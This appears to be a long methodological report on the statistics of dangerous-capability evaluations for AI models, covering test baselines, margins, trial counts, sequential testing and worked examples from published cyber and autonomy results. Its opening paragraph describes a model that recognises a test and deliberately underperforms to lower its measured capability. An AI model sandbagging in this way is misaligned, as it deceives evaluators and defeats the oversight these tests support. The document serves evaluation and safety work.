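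All of this assumes that the model under test responds to elicitation as the reference model does, which is false if it recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. If it could succeed 40% of the time but holds back in 19 trials out of 20, its measured rate is 2%, and the correction should be twentyfold rather than twofold. If it always holds back, its measured rate is zero and no margin is large enough. More trials don't solve the problem, because the same hidden behaviour affects all of them. Kaur makes a similar argument about combining different tests. The evaluator therefore needs separate evidence that the model isn't holding back, and UK AISI's template treats that evidence as part of the case that an evaluation is sufficient.

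### How large the margin should be

The case for a large margin rests partly on delay. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a set of tests that can reveal only a lower bound on how dangerous a model is. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they show a model to be past a given line is

1 − e^(−km)

where k is the sensitivity of the tests and m is how far the model's true ability exceeds the line. When the model has only just reached the line, m is zero and so is the chance of noticing. For a 95% chance of noticing by the time the model becomes dangerous, the line has to be 3/k below the dangerous level. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the sensitivity is usually difficult, so their model supports having a margin without giving its size. It also applies best to rules that treat a model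 as safe until a test shows otherwise, not to rule-out tests.

UK AISI adds that confidence in a model's inability should fall as its results approach the threshold, because the threshold may be wrong. Releasing a dangerous model also does more harm than needlessly delaying a safe one. Kaur calculates that if it is 100 times as harmful, and the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe before the test, a clean result must shift the odds by a factor of 100 to justify release.

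However, large margins make harmless models more likely to fail. If the rate of concern is 20%, a model with a measured success rate of 2% passes the shortest possible rule-out test 75% of the time with no margin, 56% with a twofold margin and 9% with an eightfold margin. The eightfold margin also raises the number of trials from 14 to 119.

A less burdensome option is to use two lines, one at the critical level and one below it. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing both at the critical level and within a certain margin of it, so that evaluators can follow a model's progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's similar idea of "indicative thresholds", scores that indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold. A generous margin is easier to justify at the lower line if crossing it only leads to more tests.

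An evaluator who adds several margins can also count the same worry more than once. Suppose the evaluator halves the 20% rate of concern in case attackers are better at elicitation, but they are no better. The test then requires 29 failures in a row, and a model with a true rate of 20% would pass 0.15% of the time, far less often than the intended 5%. If the evaluator also tightens the significance level to 1%, the test requires 44 failures and the model would pass about once in 18,000 tests. If the test task is also twice as easy as the real one, a model with a 20% success rate on the real task would score 40% on the test task and pass less than once in a billion tests. Even a model that scores 2% on the test task would pass only 41% of the time.

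Each adjustment should therefore deal with a different problem. The significance level accounts for unlucky samples, while E, T and G account for known differences between the test and the real world. An evaluator worried about weak elicitation should raise E and leave the significance level unchanged. It also helps to state which assumptions are conservative. For example, Anterola and colleagues call their model of expected harm conservative about the number of attacks but not about the success rate, because that rate already includes some improvement from AI.

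The evaluator can also set one margin for the combined gap instead of taking the worst case for each factor. Suppose E, T and G are each most likely about 1.4, with a 5% chance of exceeding 2. Multiplying the three upper values gives an eightfold margin and a 2.5% baseline. If the factors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the combined gap has only a 5% chance of exceeding 5.2, and using 5.2 as the margin gives a 3.9% baseline. If the same advance in tools would raise both E and G, they are not independent, and the evaluator should either use a wider margin or count that advance under only one of them.

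## How the baseline sets the number of trials

A lower baseline requires more trials. Clearing a model at a 1% baseline takes about ten times as many trials as at 10%, and several times more if the test must allow for occasional successes by the model.

### The shortest possible test

The shortest test that can clear a model is one in which every trial fails. Its length comes from solving the earlier equation for a run of failures, (1 − p0)^n = α, for n:

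n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p0), rounded up

With α at 5%, the numbers are as follows.

| Baseline | Trials, all failures | Chance that a model at half the baseline passes | Chance that a model at a tenth of the baseline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 24% | 77% |
| 20% | 14 | 23% | 75% |
| 10% | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1% | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |

These tests need few trials, but they fail most models that are only moderately below the baseline. Halving the success rate changes the probability of a run of failures by roughly as much as halving the number of trials, so a model at half the baseline passes with a probability of about √0.05, or 22%. To pass 80% of the time, a model needs a true success rate of about a thirteenth of the baseline.

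Engineers who test automatic emergency braking use a version of this formula with distance in place of trials. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how to use it to calculate the distance a car must cover without braking by mistake. If the car brakes by mistake even once, it fails, and the engineers have to start a new test because extending the old one would raise the risk of passing an unsafe system.

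### Allowing for some successes

An evaluator who expects a few successes can plan a longer test that tolerates them. This requires a planning rate, p1, and a target for power. The usual approximation, based on the bell curve, is

n ≈ [(z_α √(p0(1 − p0)) + z_β √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p0 − p1)]²

where z_α is 1.645 for a 5% risk of false clearance and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power.

The evaluator can find an exact design with a short search. For each permitted number of successes, the evaluator finds the smallest n at which a model at the baseline would pass no more than 5% of the time. With a baseline of 10%, the designs allow no successes in 29 trials, at most one in 46, at most two in 61, and so on. The evaluator then picks the first design that a model at the planning rate would pass at least 80% of the time. In the table below, the planning rate is half the baseline.

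| Baseline | Planning rate | Trials, approximate formula | Trials, exact design | Successes permitted | Power of exact design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 23 | 23 | 7 | 80% |
| 20% | 10% | 83 | 82 | 10 | 81% |
| 10% | 5% | 183 | 179 | 11 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1,990 | 1,941 | 12 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 20,052 | 19,439 | 12 | 82% |

At baselines of 10% and below, the permitted number of successes barely changes, because the test depends almost entirely on the expected number of successes. The test has to distinguish about 19 expected successes from about 10, which takes ten times as many trials when the success rates are ten times lower.

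Adding a trial can reduce power. With a baseline of 20%, the exact test allows at most ten successes in either 82 or 83 trials, so the 83rd trial gives the model another chance to exceed that limit, and power drops to 79.5%. An evaluator who takes 83 from the approximate formula and then applies the exact test therefore just misses the target power.

The planning rate (p1) affects the number of trials as much as the baseline (p0) does. With p0 at 10%, a p1 of 2% requires 61 trials, 5% requires 179, and 8% requires about 1,300, because the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates. A few pilot runs can suggest a realistic p1, but the evaluator should leave them out of the final count.

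Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derived exact tests and power curves of this kind and applied them to published evaluation data. They found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability relied on tests with too little statistical power to support the policy claims based on them. This is plausible because many of these tests are short, but it depends on the baselines they inferred from those claims. With higher baselines, fewer of the tests would count as underpowered.

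### Stopping early

An evaluator who watches the results to decide when to stop loses the 5% guarantee of a fixed-length test. Suppose the baseline is 10% and the evaluator plans 29 trials but sees one success. The evaluator extends the test to 46 trials, where one success is acceptable, and after a second success extends it to 61. Each of the three designs is valid alone, but using them in sequence gives a model at the baseline a 9% chance of passing.

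A sequential test is designed to account for repeated looks at the results. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) sets out its decision rule. After every trial, the evaluator compares how probable the results so far would be under two specific success rates, which are p1 and p0 for a rule-out test.

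1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After a failure, multiply the ratio by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), which is slightly above 1. After a success, multiply it by p1/p0, which is well below 1.
3. If the ratio reaches an upper limit A, stop and clear the model.
4. If it falls to a lower limit B, stop without clearing the model. Otherwise, run another trial.

Wald set A at (1 − β)/α and B at β/(1 − α), where α is the risk of false clearance and β is 1 minus the target power. With α at 5% and power at 80%, A is 16 and B is about 0.21.

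With a baseline of 10% and a planning rate of 2%, each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.089 and each success divides it by 5. A model that fails every trial passes the test after 33 trials. Each success requires about 19 more failures to offset it, and a success on the first trial ends the test without a pass. A model with a true rate of 2% needs about 44 trials on average and passes 89% of the time, whereas the fixed-length test needs 61 trials for 88% power.

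The sequential test uses 27% fewer trials, or 46% fewer if the model never succeeds. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The saving depends on which fixed-length test is used for comparison. A model that never succeeds would pass the shortest one in 29 trials, four fewer than the sequential test needs. Betschinske and colleagues found the same in driving tests. At a 1% risk of passing an unsafe system, Wald's sequential test could require less driving than the shortest fixed distance only if engineers accepted failing about 92% of systems that perform at the planning rate. They see its main advantage as allowing engineers to stop or continue testing after unwelcome events.

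Wald's limits are also approximate. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) notes that they guarantee only that the sum of the two error rates stays within the planned total, so one rate can exceed its own target. In the 2% example, the risk of false clearance is 5.3%, above the 5% target. Raising A to 1/α = 20 keeps the risk within 5%, but a model with no successes then needs 36 trials to clear instead of 33.

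The planning rate, p1, matters more here than in a fixed-length test because it determines how much each result counts. If p1 is 5% instead of 2%, a model that never succeeds needs 52 trials to clear. At 9% it needs 251, and the number grows without limit as p1 approaches p0. If p1 is set below the model's true rate, the model is less likely to clear than planned. For example, the test planned at 2% clears a model with a true rate of 5% only about 43% of the time.

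*A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2018) reverses the order of planning. The researcher first sets the maximum number of trials and the error rates, then derives the alternative rate from them, and reconsiders the plan if that rate looks unreasonable. If the test reaches the maximum number of trials without a decision, a final cut-off determines the result. In a rule-out test, the simplest cautious rule is to treat an undecided model as not cleared, which loses some power but cannot increase false clearances.

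Placing p1 on the wrong side of the baseline is a worse mistake. Betschinske and colleagues describe a driving proposal in which the favourable hypothesis was the acceptable failure rate and the unfavourable one was a worse rate. In a capability test with a 10% baseline, the equivalent would be to compare 10% with, say, 20%. The test would then clear a model exactly at the baseline about 80% of the time. The guarantee holds only if both rates are at or below the baseline.

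*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should adopt sequential methods because a benchmark of fixed size is too large for some purposes and too small for others. UK AISI's early-stopping tool, optstop, saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs in its trials. These savings depend partly on how many runs were originally planned, and an evaluator trying to clear a model near its baseline should expect much smaller ones.

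### Bounding one model or comparing two

Kaur audited eight public test suites, ranging from 250 to 2,100 prompts, to see which claims their size could support. Kaur distinguishes estimating an upper limit on one model's rate of harmful output from showing that one model's rate is lower than another's, two tasks that evaluators often confuse.

The shortest-test formula applies to the first task. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed at a rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely cited suite of 520 prompts.

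Detecting a difference between two models is much harder. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has half that, the suites would detect the difference 15% to 59% of the time, and AdvBench would detect it 23% of the time. Kaur calculates that 80% power requires about 3,679 prompts for each model, or 7,358 in all. An exact test of one model against a fixed 1% baseline has slightly more than 80% power with 1,941 prompts. A developer who uses an earlier model as the reference therefore needs almost four times as many trials as one with a fixed baseline, because both success rates are uncertain.

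Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite, so the audit covers their size but not their quality. Two of the eight do not measure harmful output. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice knowledge test.

Kaur also calculates how many clean results would shift the odds that a model is dangerous by a given factor. If a dangerous model has a harm rate of 1% and an acceptable one has half that, shifting the odds by a factor of 100 takes 915 clean results. If the dangerous model's rate is 0.01% and the acceptable model's is still half that, it takes 92,097. These numbers depend heavily on the rate assumed for the acceptable model. If that rate were zero, 459 clean results would be enough in the 1% case.

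### Correlated trials

All these numbers assume independent trials. The earlier correction for grouped prompts, called the design effect, is

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. Repeated runs of one task also form a group. To allow for the correlation, the evaluator multiplies the planned number of trials by D.

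A test with a 1% baseline might use 30 templates with ten prompts each, for a total of 300 prompts, one more than the minimum. If the correlation within each template is 0.1, D is 1.9 and the evaluator would need about 570 prompts.

Kaur warns that the design effect is only a rough guide for a count of successes, and recommends the beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own success rate drawn from a common distribution. Under the beta-binomial model, a test with the original 300 prompts has a 12% chance of clearing an AI model whose success rate equals the baseline, well above the intended 5%. Using 43 templates, or 430 prompts, would bring that chance below 5%. The design effect overstates the number of prompts needed here, but 300 is too few by either method.

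Adding templates is usually better than adding prompts to the existing ones. If an evaluator writes more prompts for the same 30 templates, the number of independent sources of information stays at 30, and each new prompt adds less than the last.

### Several capabilities

Whether several tests need a statistical correction depends on how the evaluator combines them. If a model must pass every test to be cleared, the risk of false clearance stays within 5% without a correction, as with the per-task baselines described earlier. If passing any one test is enough, the risk rises, and a model at the baseline on three independent tests would be cleared 14% of the time. A team can apply this second rule unintentionally, for instance by trying several agent set-ups and citing only the one with the lowest score.

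The same problem arises when each test supports a separate decision. A developer might test ten capabilities and drop a different safeguard after each clearance. If the model is at the baseline on all ten and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance of at least one false clearance. To keep that chance within 5%, the developer can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests, giving each test a significance level of 0.5%. Clearing a capability with no successes then takes 51 trials instead of 29 at a 10% baseline, and 528 instead of 299 at a 1% baseline.

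Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction and another based on Simes's method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of m with iα/m. If any p-value is at or below its threshold, the evaluator can conclude that the model is below the baseline on at least one capability, which is too weak a conclusion for most safety decisions. Hochberg's procedure applies the idea to individual capabilities and clears all ten if every p-value is 5% or less. A model that fails all 29 trials on each of ten capabilities would therefore need no extra trials at a 10% baseline. The procedure assumes that the test results are independent or positively related.

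In a rule-in test, a correction favours the developer. It reduces false alarms by requiring stronger evidence that the model has each capability, but this also makes the tests more likely to miss dangerous models. An evaluator who uses rule-in tests as warnings therefore has good reason to leave them uncorrected and follow up the false alarms.

A safe model that must pass every test will often fail at least one, but running more trials per test makes this less likely. With a baseline of 10% and 61 trials for each of ten capabilities, a model with a true success rate of 2% on every capability would pass all ten tests only 27% of the time. With 103 trials per capability and up to five successes allowed in each test, it would pass all ten 84% of the time.

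### Baselines too low to test directly

Kaur treats 100,000 trials as a feasible maximum, but at a baseline of 1 in 100,000, even the shortest test takes about three times that many. For harms this rare, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence, such as results from a more discriminating procedure. With the 90% and 10% success rates in Kaur's earlier example, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

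An evaluator can also divide the task into stages. If a model must pass two stages in order, its overall success rate is its chance of passing the first multiplied by its chance of passing the second once it has passed the first. Each chance can be much higher than the overall rate, so testing it takes fewer trials. Betschinske and colleagues describe a version for driving in which engineers estimate each factor separately and add the error risks. To rule out an overall rate of 0.1%, an evaluator could rule out a rate of 3% at each stage with a 2.5% risk of error, since 3% of 3% is 0.09%. This takes 122 failures at each stage, or 244 in total, compared with 2,995 for the whole task.

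*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses all the stages together. It finds the combination of stage success rates that gives the highest overall rate while leaving at least a 5% chance that every trial fails. For the same example, this method needs only 47 failures at each stage.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply a worst-case calculation to Google DeepMind's milestone method, which starts an AI agent from a prepared state at each milestone of a longer task. On one task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Google DeepMind used a Bayesian calculation to put the chance of completing the task in one trial below 1 in 2,700. The worst-case calculation implies an upper limit of about 1 in 16,600 at 97.5% confidence. An evaluator testing the whole task directly would need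 about 61,000 attempts with no successes to establish that limit.

Forty partial runs can replace 61,000 complete ones only under strong assumptions. The prepared states must be no harder for the agent than the states it would reach by itself, the agent must be unable to skip a milestone or find another route, and its chance of passing a milestone must never exceed the measured rate, whatever has happened before. The last assumption fails if success at different milestones has a shared hidden cause. Suppose an agent finds a good strategy in one campaign out of ten, and passes every milestone in those campaigns and none in the others. Tested from a fresh start at each of four milestones, it passes each 10% of the time, which suggests an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 when the real rate is 1 in 10.

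The result also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at individual milestones an attacker could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty failures support a limit of 185 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same failures support a limit of only ten. Many real tasks are closer to the second case, since a hacker who has broken into one computer can usually stay there while trying to reach the next.

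Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the milestone method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They found that its estimates had less random variation than those from running the whole task, but were too low on many realistic tasks because of the method's restrictive assumptions. Google DeepMind's other method, in which a human expert helps the agent and the estimate allows for that help, underestimated the success rate on every task, and by more. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the formula that converts the help into a probability.

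In a rule-out test, underestimation is the more dangerous error because it leads to false clearances that extra runs won't prevent. To check the milestone estimate, an evaluator can take a similar but easier task that the model sometimes completes and compare the product of its stage success rates with its overall success rate. A close match would be somewhat reassuring, though the harder task might still have shortcuts that the easier one lacks.

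Tail estimation makes a rare event more common, then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one such method, importance sampling. Researchers alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often. They then sample from this unsafe version and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the altered one. The results matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

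This method works on individual answers to a given prompt and requires access to the model's internals. It would be much harder to apply to a long task in which an agent takes hundreds of steps and uses outside software. It also depends on the unsafe version producing all the important kinds of harmful answer. If that version almost never gives one kind that the original model gives, a modest sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

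*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* criticises such estimates for lacking a guarantee of accuracy. Its method searches for harmful continuations and adds up their exact probabilities under the original model. The total cannot exceed the true rate, so it is a reliable lower limit even for very rare outputs. However, it cannot show that a model's rate is low enough, because the true rate may be higher.

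## How far the verdict depends on the baseline

Two people can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because they use different baselines. The choice of baseline hardly matters for some results, but for others a change of a few percentage points alters the verdict. Anyone who has the number of trials and successes can check how much the baseline matters by repeating the calculation with different values.

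### The same results at five baselines

On the deduplication task, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, and Anthropic reported both as above its 20% threshold. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 30, which Anthropic described as "below our threshold but close to it." All three models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so they serve here only as examples of the method.

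Opus 4 passes the rule-in test because a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would succeed 15 or more times in 46 trials about 3% of the time. Sonnet 4 does not pass, since such a model would match or beat its result 21% of the time. Neither comes close to passing the rule-out test, where the probability of an equal or lower score is 99% for Opus 4 and 89% for Sonnet 4.

This does not mean Opus 4 is better at the task. The observed rates differ by five percentage points, or about half a standard error, and Anthropic ran Opus 4 more often. If Sonnet 4 had succeeded in 32 of 116 trials, the same observed rate, its rule-in probability would also have been about 3%.

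The table shows the results of both tests at other baselines. The number in brackets is the smaller of the rule-in and rule-out probabilities, and it must be 0.05 or less for a verdict.

| Baseline | Claude Opus 4 (15 of 46) | Claude Sonnet 4 (8 of 29) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (4 of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Above (under 0.001) | Above (0.006) | Undecided (0.35) |
| 15% | Above (0.002) | Undecided (0.059) | Undecided (0.52) |
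| 20% | Above (0.030) | Undecided (0.21) | Undecided (0.26) |
| 30% | Undecided (0.40) | Undecided (0.48) | Below (0.030) |
| 40% | Undecided (0.19) | Undecided (0.12) | Below (0.002) |

Anthropic's reading favoured the developer only in the result for 3.7 Sonnet. With 30 trials and a 20% baseline, an exact test clears a model only if it succeeds at most twice. But Anthropic had a second test of the same ability, a set of 42 software problems with a 50% line, on which 3.7 Sonnet solved an average of 9.65 problems over 20 attempts. That is 193 successes in 840, which puts the model below any baseline above about 26%.

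Anthropic tested one ability against a 20% baseline on deduplication and a 50% baseline on software problems. Swapping the baselines would reverse the verdicts on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. At 50%, an exact test would find both models below the baseline on deduplication, with p-values of about 0.01. Both would be far above a 20% baseline on the software problems, where they solved 40% and 37%. The tasks differ enough that they may need different baselines, but Anthropic tied the 50% to its own description of the ability, which refers to a majority of tasks, and gave no comparable reason for the 20%.

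### The tipping baseline

Each result has at most two tipping baselines, the values of p0 at which the verdict changes, so an evaluator doesn't need to try one baseline after another.

In a rule-in test, the probability of x or more successes in n trials rises steadily as the baseline rises. It therefore stays at or below α for every baseline up to some value L and exceeds α for every baseline beyond it. L is the solution of

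P(X ≥ x when p = L) = α

This is also the definition of the lower Clopper–Pearson limit. In a rule-out test, the probability of x or fewer successes falls as the baseline rises, so the model clears every baseline from U upwards, where

P(X ≤ x when p = U) = α

U is the upper limit, so the two tipping baselines are the one-sided confidence limits. In a spreadsheet, the formulas are:

L = BETA.INV(α, x, n − x + 1)

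U = BETA.INV(1 − α, x + 1, n − x)

| Deduplication result | Above every baseline up to | Below every baseline from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 15 of 46 | 21.3% | 45.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 8 of 29 | 14.5% | 44.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4 of 30 | 4.7% | 28.0% |

Opus 4 narrowly passes the rule-in test at a 20% baseline. Its result would have been undecided if the baseline had been 22% or if it had succeeded one fewer time.

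How much this matters depends on how the policy treats an undecided result. Anthropic used the task to rule the ability out. Only the upper tipping baseline matters in a rule-out test, because a model that isn't below the baseline is treated the same whether it is above it or undecided. Neither Opus 4 nor Sonnet 4 can be shown to fall below any baseline up to 44%. Anthropic concluded that the task was saturated and no longer useful for ruling out the ability in these models, and it would have reached the same conclusion with a baseline of 10% or 40%. The lower tipping baseline matters for claiming that the models have the ability, and that claim fails for Sonnet 4 at any baseline above 14.5%.

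### Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and that no earlier model had completed it.

A model with a 5% success rate would succeed three or more times in ten attempts about 1% of the time, so Mythos Preview is above a 5% baseline. With a 10% baseline, the probability is about 7% and the result is undecided. The verdict changes from above the baseline to undecided at 8.7%. The result would clear the model only at baselines of 60.7% or more.

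AISI didn't need a baseline to conclude that the model is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network, because a single success is enough to show that something is possible. Estimating how often an attacker would succeed does require a baseline. AISI also warned that its simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the 30% may overstate the model's success rate against a well-defended company.

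With ten attempts, one success can move the tipping baseline a long way. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in 2 of 10 runs. Two successes give a tipping baseline of 3.7%, so the verdict on GPT-5.5 was undecided at a 5% baseline. About two weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10, which puts the model above the 5% baseline.

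The same post reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. This raises the lower tipping baseline from 8.7% to 30.4%, so the model now counts as above baselines of 10%, 20% and 30%. The improvement from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour would occur 18% of the time. The newer version also completed AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of improvement, because the earlier version had never completed that network.

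For some results, the choice of baseline hardly affects the verdict. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished; an infrastructure fault cut one more short. Their lower tipping baselines are 77.9% and 76.2%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's to 66.1%, which is still above any baseline that a policy is likely to use.

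Mathur also gives the median cost of a successful run, $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If these are close to the average costs, the earlier budget formula converts the tipping baselines to dollar amounts. GPT-6.2 Astra is above the baseline under any policy that sets the affordable cost per successful attack at $216 or more, and GPT-6 Astra is above it at $563 or more.

The doubt about these results comes from a setup error that gave both models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The measured success rate therefore applies to an attacker who is already inside the network. Someone whose baseline is for break-ins from outside can't compare it with these counts, however far the counts exceed it.

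### Checking a verdict against several baselines

An evaluator can carry out the whole check in four steps:

1. List every baseline that someone could reasonably defend for this task, with the reasoning behind each. All of them must use the same definitions of a trial and a success as the test.
2. Calculate the rule-in and rule-out probabilities at each baseline, and write down what the policy would require in each case.
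3. Report the two tipping baselines together with the number of trials, the number of successes and the significance level.
4. If a tipping baseline falls inside the list, identify the assumption that separates the baselines on either side of it.

For the first Mythos Preview result, the list might come from the attempts formula. The table uses five combinations of attempts and tolerated probability, with no margin for better elicitation.

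| Attacker's attempts and tolerated chance of success | Baseline | Verdict on 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 attempts, 10% | 0.21% | Above (under 0.001) |
| 10 attempts, 10% | 1.0% | Above (under 0.001) |
| 2 attempts, 10% | 5.1% | Above (0.012) |
| 1 attempt, 10% | 10% | Undecided (0.070) |
| 1 attempt, 50% | 50% | Undecided (0.17) |

A policy that requires proof of inability would treat the model as dangerous in all five cases, so the evaluator would need no further analysis. A policy that acts only on proof of ability would give different answers. If it tolerates a 10% chance of a successful attack, the verdict depends on whether the attacker gets one attempt or two. That depends on how defenders respond to a failed intrusion, which people who study real intrusions can judge better than people who run models. A twofold margin for elicitation would also settle the verdict, since it would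 halve the one-attempt baseline to 5%.

When a dispute over the baseline can't be resolved, a developer can set two thresholds, using the lowest defensible baseline to rule a capability out and the highest to rule it in. Anthropic used a rule of this form for a 13-part virology task in which the model had to plan how to acquire a pathogen. A score below 50% ruled out the need for stronger safeguards, a score above 80% indicated that need, and anything in between called for further evaluation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, so the task did not settle whether it needed stronger safeguards.

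Those two lines don't account for chance. If the score were a count of successes in 50 trials, an exact test would clear a model at 18 or fewer and rule the capability in at 45 or more. A score from 19 to 44 would require further evaluation, which reflects the uncertainty but leaves much of the decision to later evidence.

Readers can do these calculations themselves only if developers publish the counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one measure of harmful output reported with exact numbers of both events and trials. Kaur also recommends publishing the upper confidence limit, which is the upper tipping baseline, and notes that this costs a laboratory nothing. For example, no harmful outputs in 520 prompts would give a limit of 0.57%, or one in 174.

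### What a wrong baseline costs

Suppose an evaluator runs 50 trials with a baseline of 20% and clears the model if it succeeds five times or fewer. A model with a true success rate of 20% would pass 4.8% of the time, so the risk of false clearance is below 5%. But if the dangerous rate is really 10%, a model at that rate would pass 62% of the time, and the evaluator could not tell from the results that the baseline was too high.

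More trials make this error worse. With 100 trials, the exact test at a 20% baseline allows up to 13 successes, and a model with a true rate of 10% passes 88% of the time. With 200 trials it allows up to 30 successes, and the same model passes 99% of the time. The larger test more reliably detects that the model's rate is below 20%, but that is no longer the relevant comparison.

A baseline that is too low has the opposite effect. The table compares the test at a 20% baseline with one at 10%, which allows at most one success in 50 trials.

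| Model's true success rate | Cleared with a 20% baseline | Cleared with a 10% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Over 99.9% | 74% |
| 5% | 96% | 28% |
| 10% | 62% | 3.4% |
| 15% | 22% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 0.02% |

If the dangerous rate is really 20%, testing at 10% almost never clears a dangerous model, but it fails 72% of models with a true rate of 5%, which the correct 20% test would nearly always clear. With enough trials, the test at 10% will clear a model at 5%, but no number of trials will reliably clear a harmless model whose rate is between 10% and 20%, because that rate is above the baseline in use.

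A small doubt about the baseline can add more risk of passing a dangerous model than the 5% the test was designed to allow. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the dangerous rate is 20% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. A model exactly at the true dangerous rate then has a 10.5% chance of passing a test that uses the 20% baseline, more than twice the planned risk. Most of that chance comes from the possibility that the dangerous rate is 10%.

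Where the dangerous rate is very low, the error can be much larger. A model with a harm rate of 1% would get through 520 prompts with no harmful output only 0.5% of the time. By Kaur's figures, a model with a harm rate of 0.01% would do so 95% of the time. Extending the test to 10,000 prompts lowers that figure to 37%. The effect is the opposite of that in the example with 50, 100 and 200 trials because Kaur's test allows no harmful outputs however long it runs, so a longer test rules out lower rates. If the evaluator kept the baseline at 1% and allowed more harmful outputs as the test grew, the longer test would clear the model with the 0.01% harm rate almost every time.

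### Baseline, significance level and number of trials

Evaluators can also change a verdict by choosing a different significance level, α, though the effect is usually smaller. The table shows the most successes a model can have in 50 trials and still be cleared.

| Baseline | α = 1% | α = 5% | α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 30% | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 40% | 11 | 13 | 15 |

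Raising α tenfold, from 1% to 10%, allows between one and four more successes. Doubling the baseline from 20% to 40% at α = 5% allows eight more. The shortest possible test needs ten times as many trials if the baseline is ten times lower, but only 77% more if α is ten times lower (0.5% instead of 5%).

The deduplication results follow the same pattern. For Opus 4, moving α from 1% to 10% shifts the lower tipping baseline from 17.6% to 23.4%. The 20% line lies inside that range, so an evaluator using the stricter α of 1% would call the result undecided. Sonnet 4 remains undecided at 20% even with α at 10%. By comparison, the baselines in the attempts table range from 0.21% to 50%, and a different view of the attacker could justify each one.

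A stricter α gives some protection against a baseline that is too high, because it lowers the number of successes allowed. With α at 1%, the 20% test allows three successes, and a model with a true success rate of 10% passes 25% of the time instead of 62%. A 25% pass rate is still far too high if a 10% success rate is dangerous.

Adding trials brings the two tipping baselines closer together around the model's true rate. If Opus 4 had succeeded in 150 of 460 trials, the same observed rate over ten times as many trials, the undecided range would have shrunk from 21–46% to about 29–36%. The verdict at a 40% baseline would have changed from undecided to below. The verdicts at 10%, 15% and 20% would have stayed the same, and the verdict at 30% would still have been undecided.

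Extra trials are therefore worth running when the baseline falls in the undecided range and the model's rate is probably some distance from it. The first Mythos Preview result at a 10% baseline is an example. If AISI had planned 20 attempts and seen six successes, the rule-in probability would have been about 1% instead of 7%. A 20% baseline would have required more attempts, since 15 successes in 50 would fall just short (6%) and 18 in 60 would be enough (4%).

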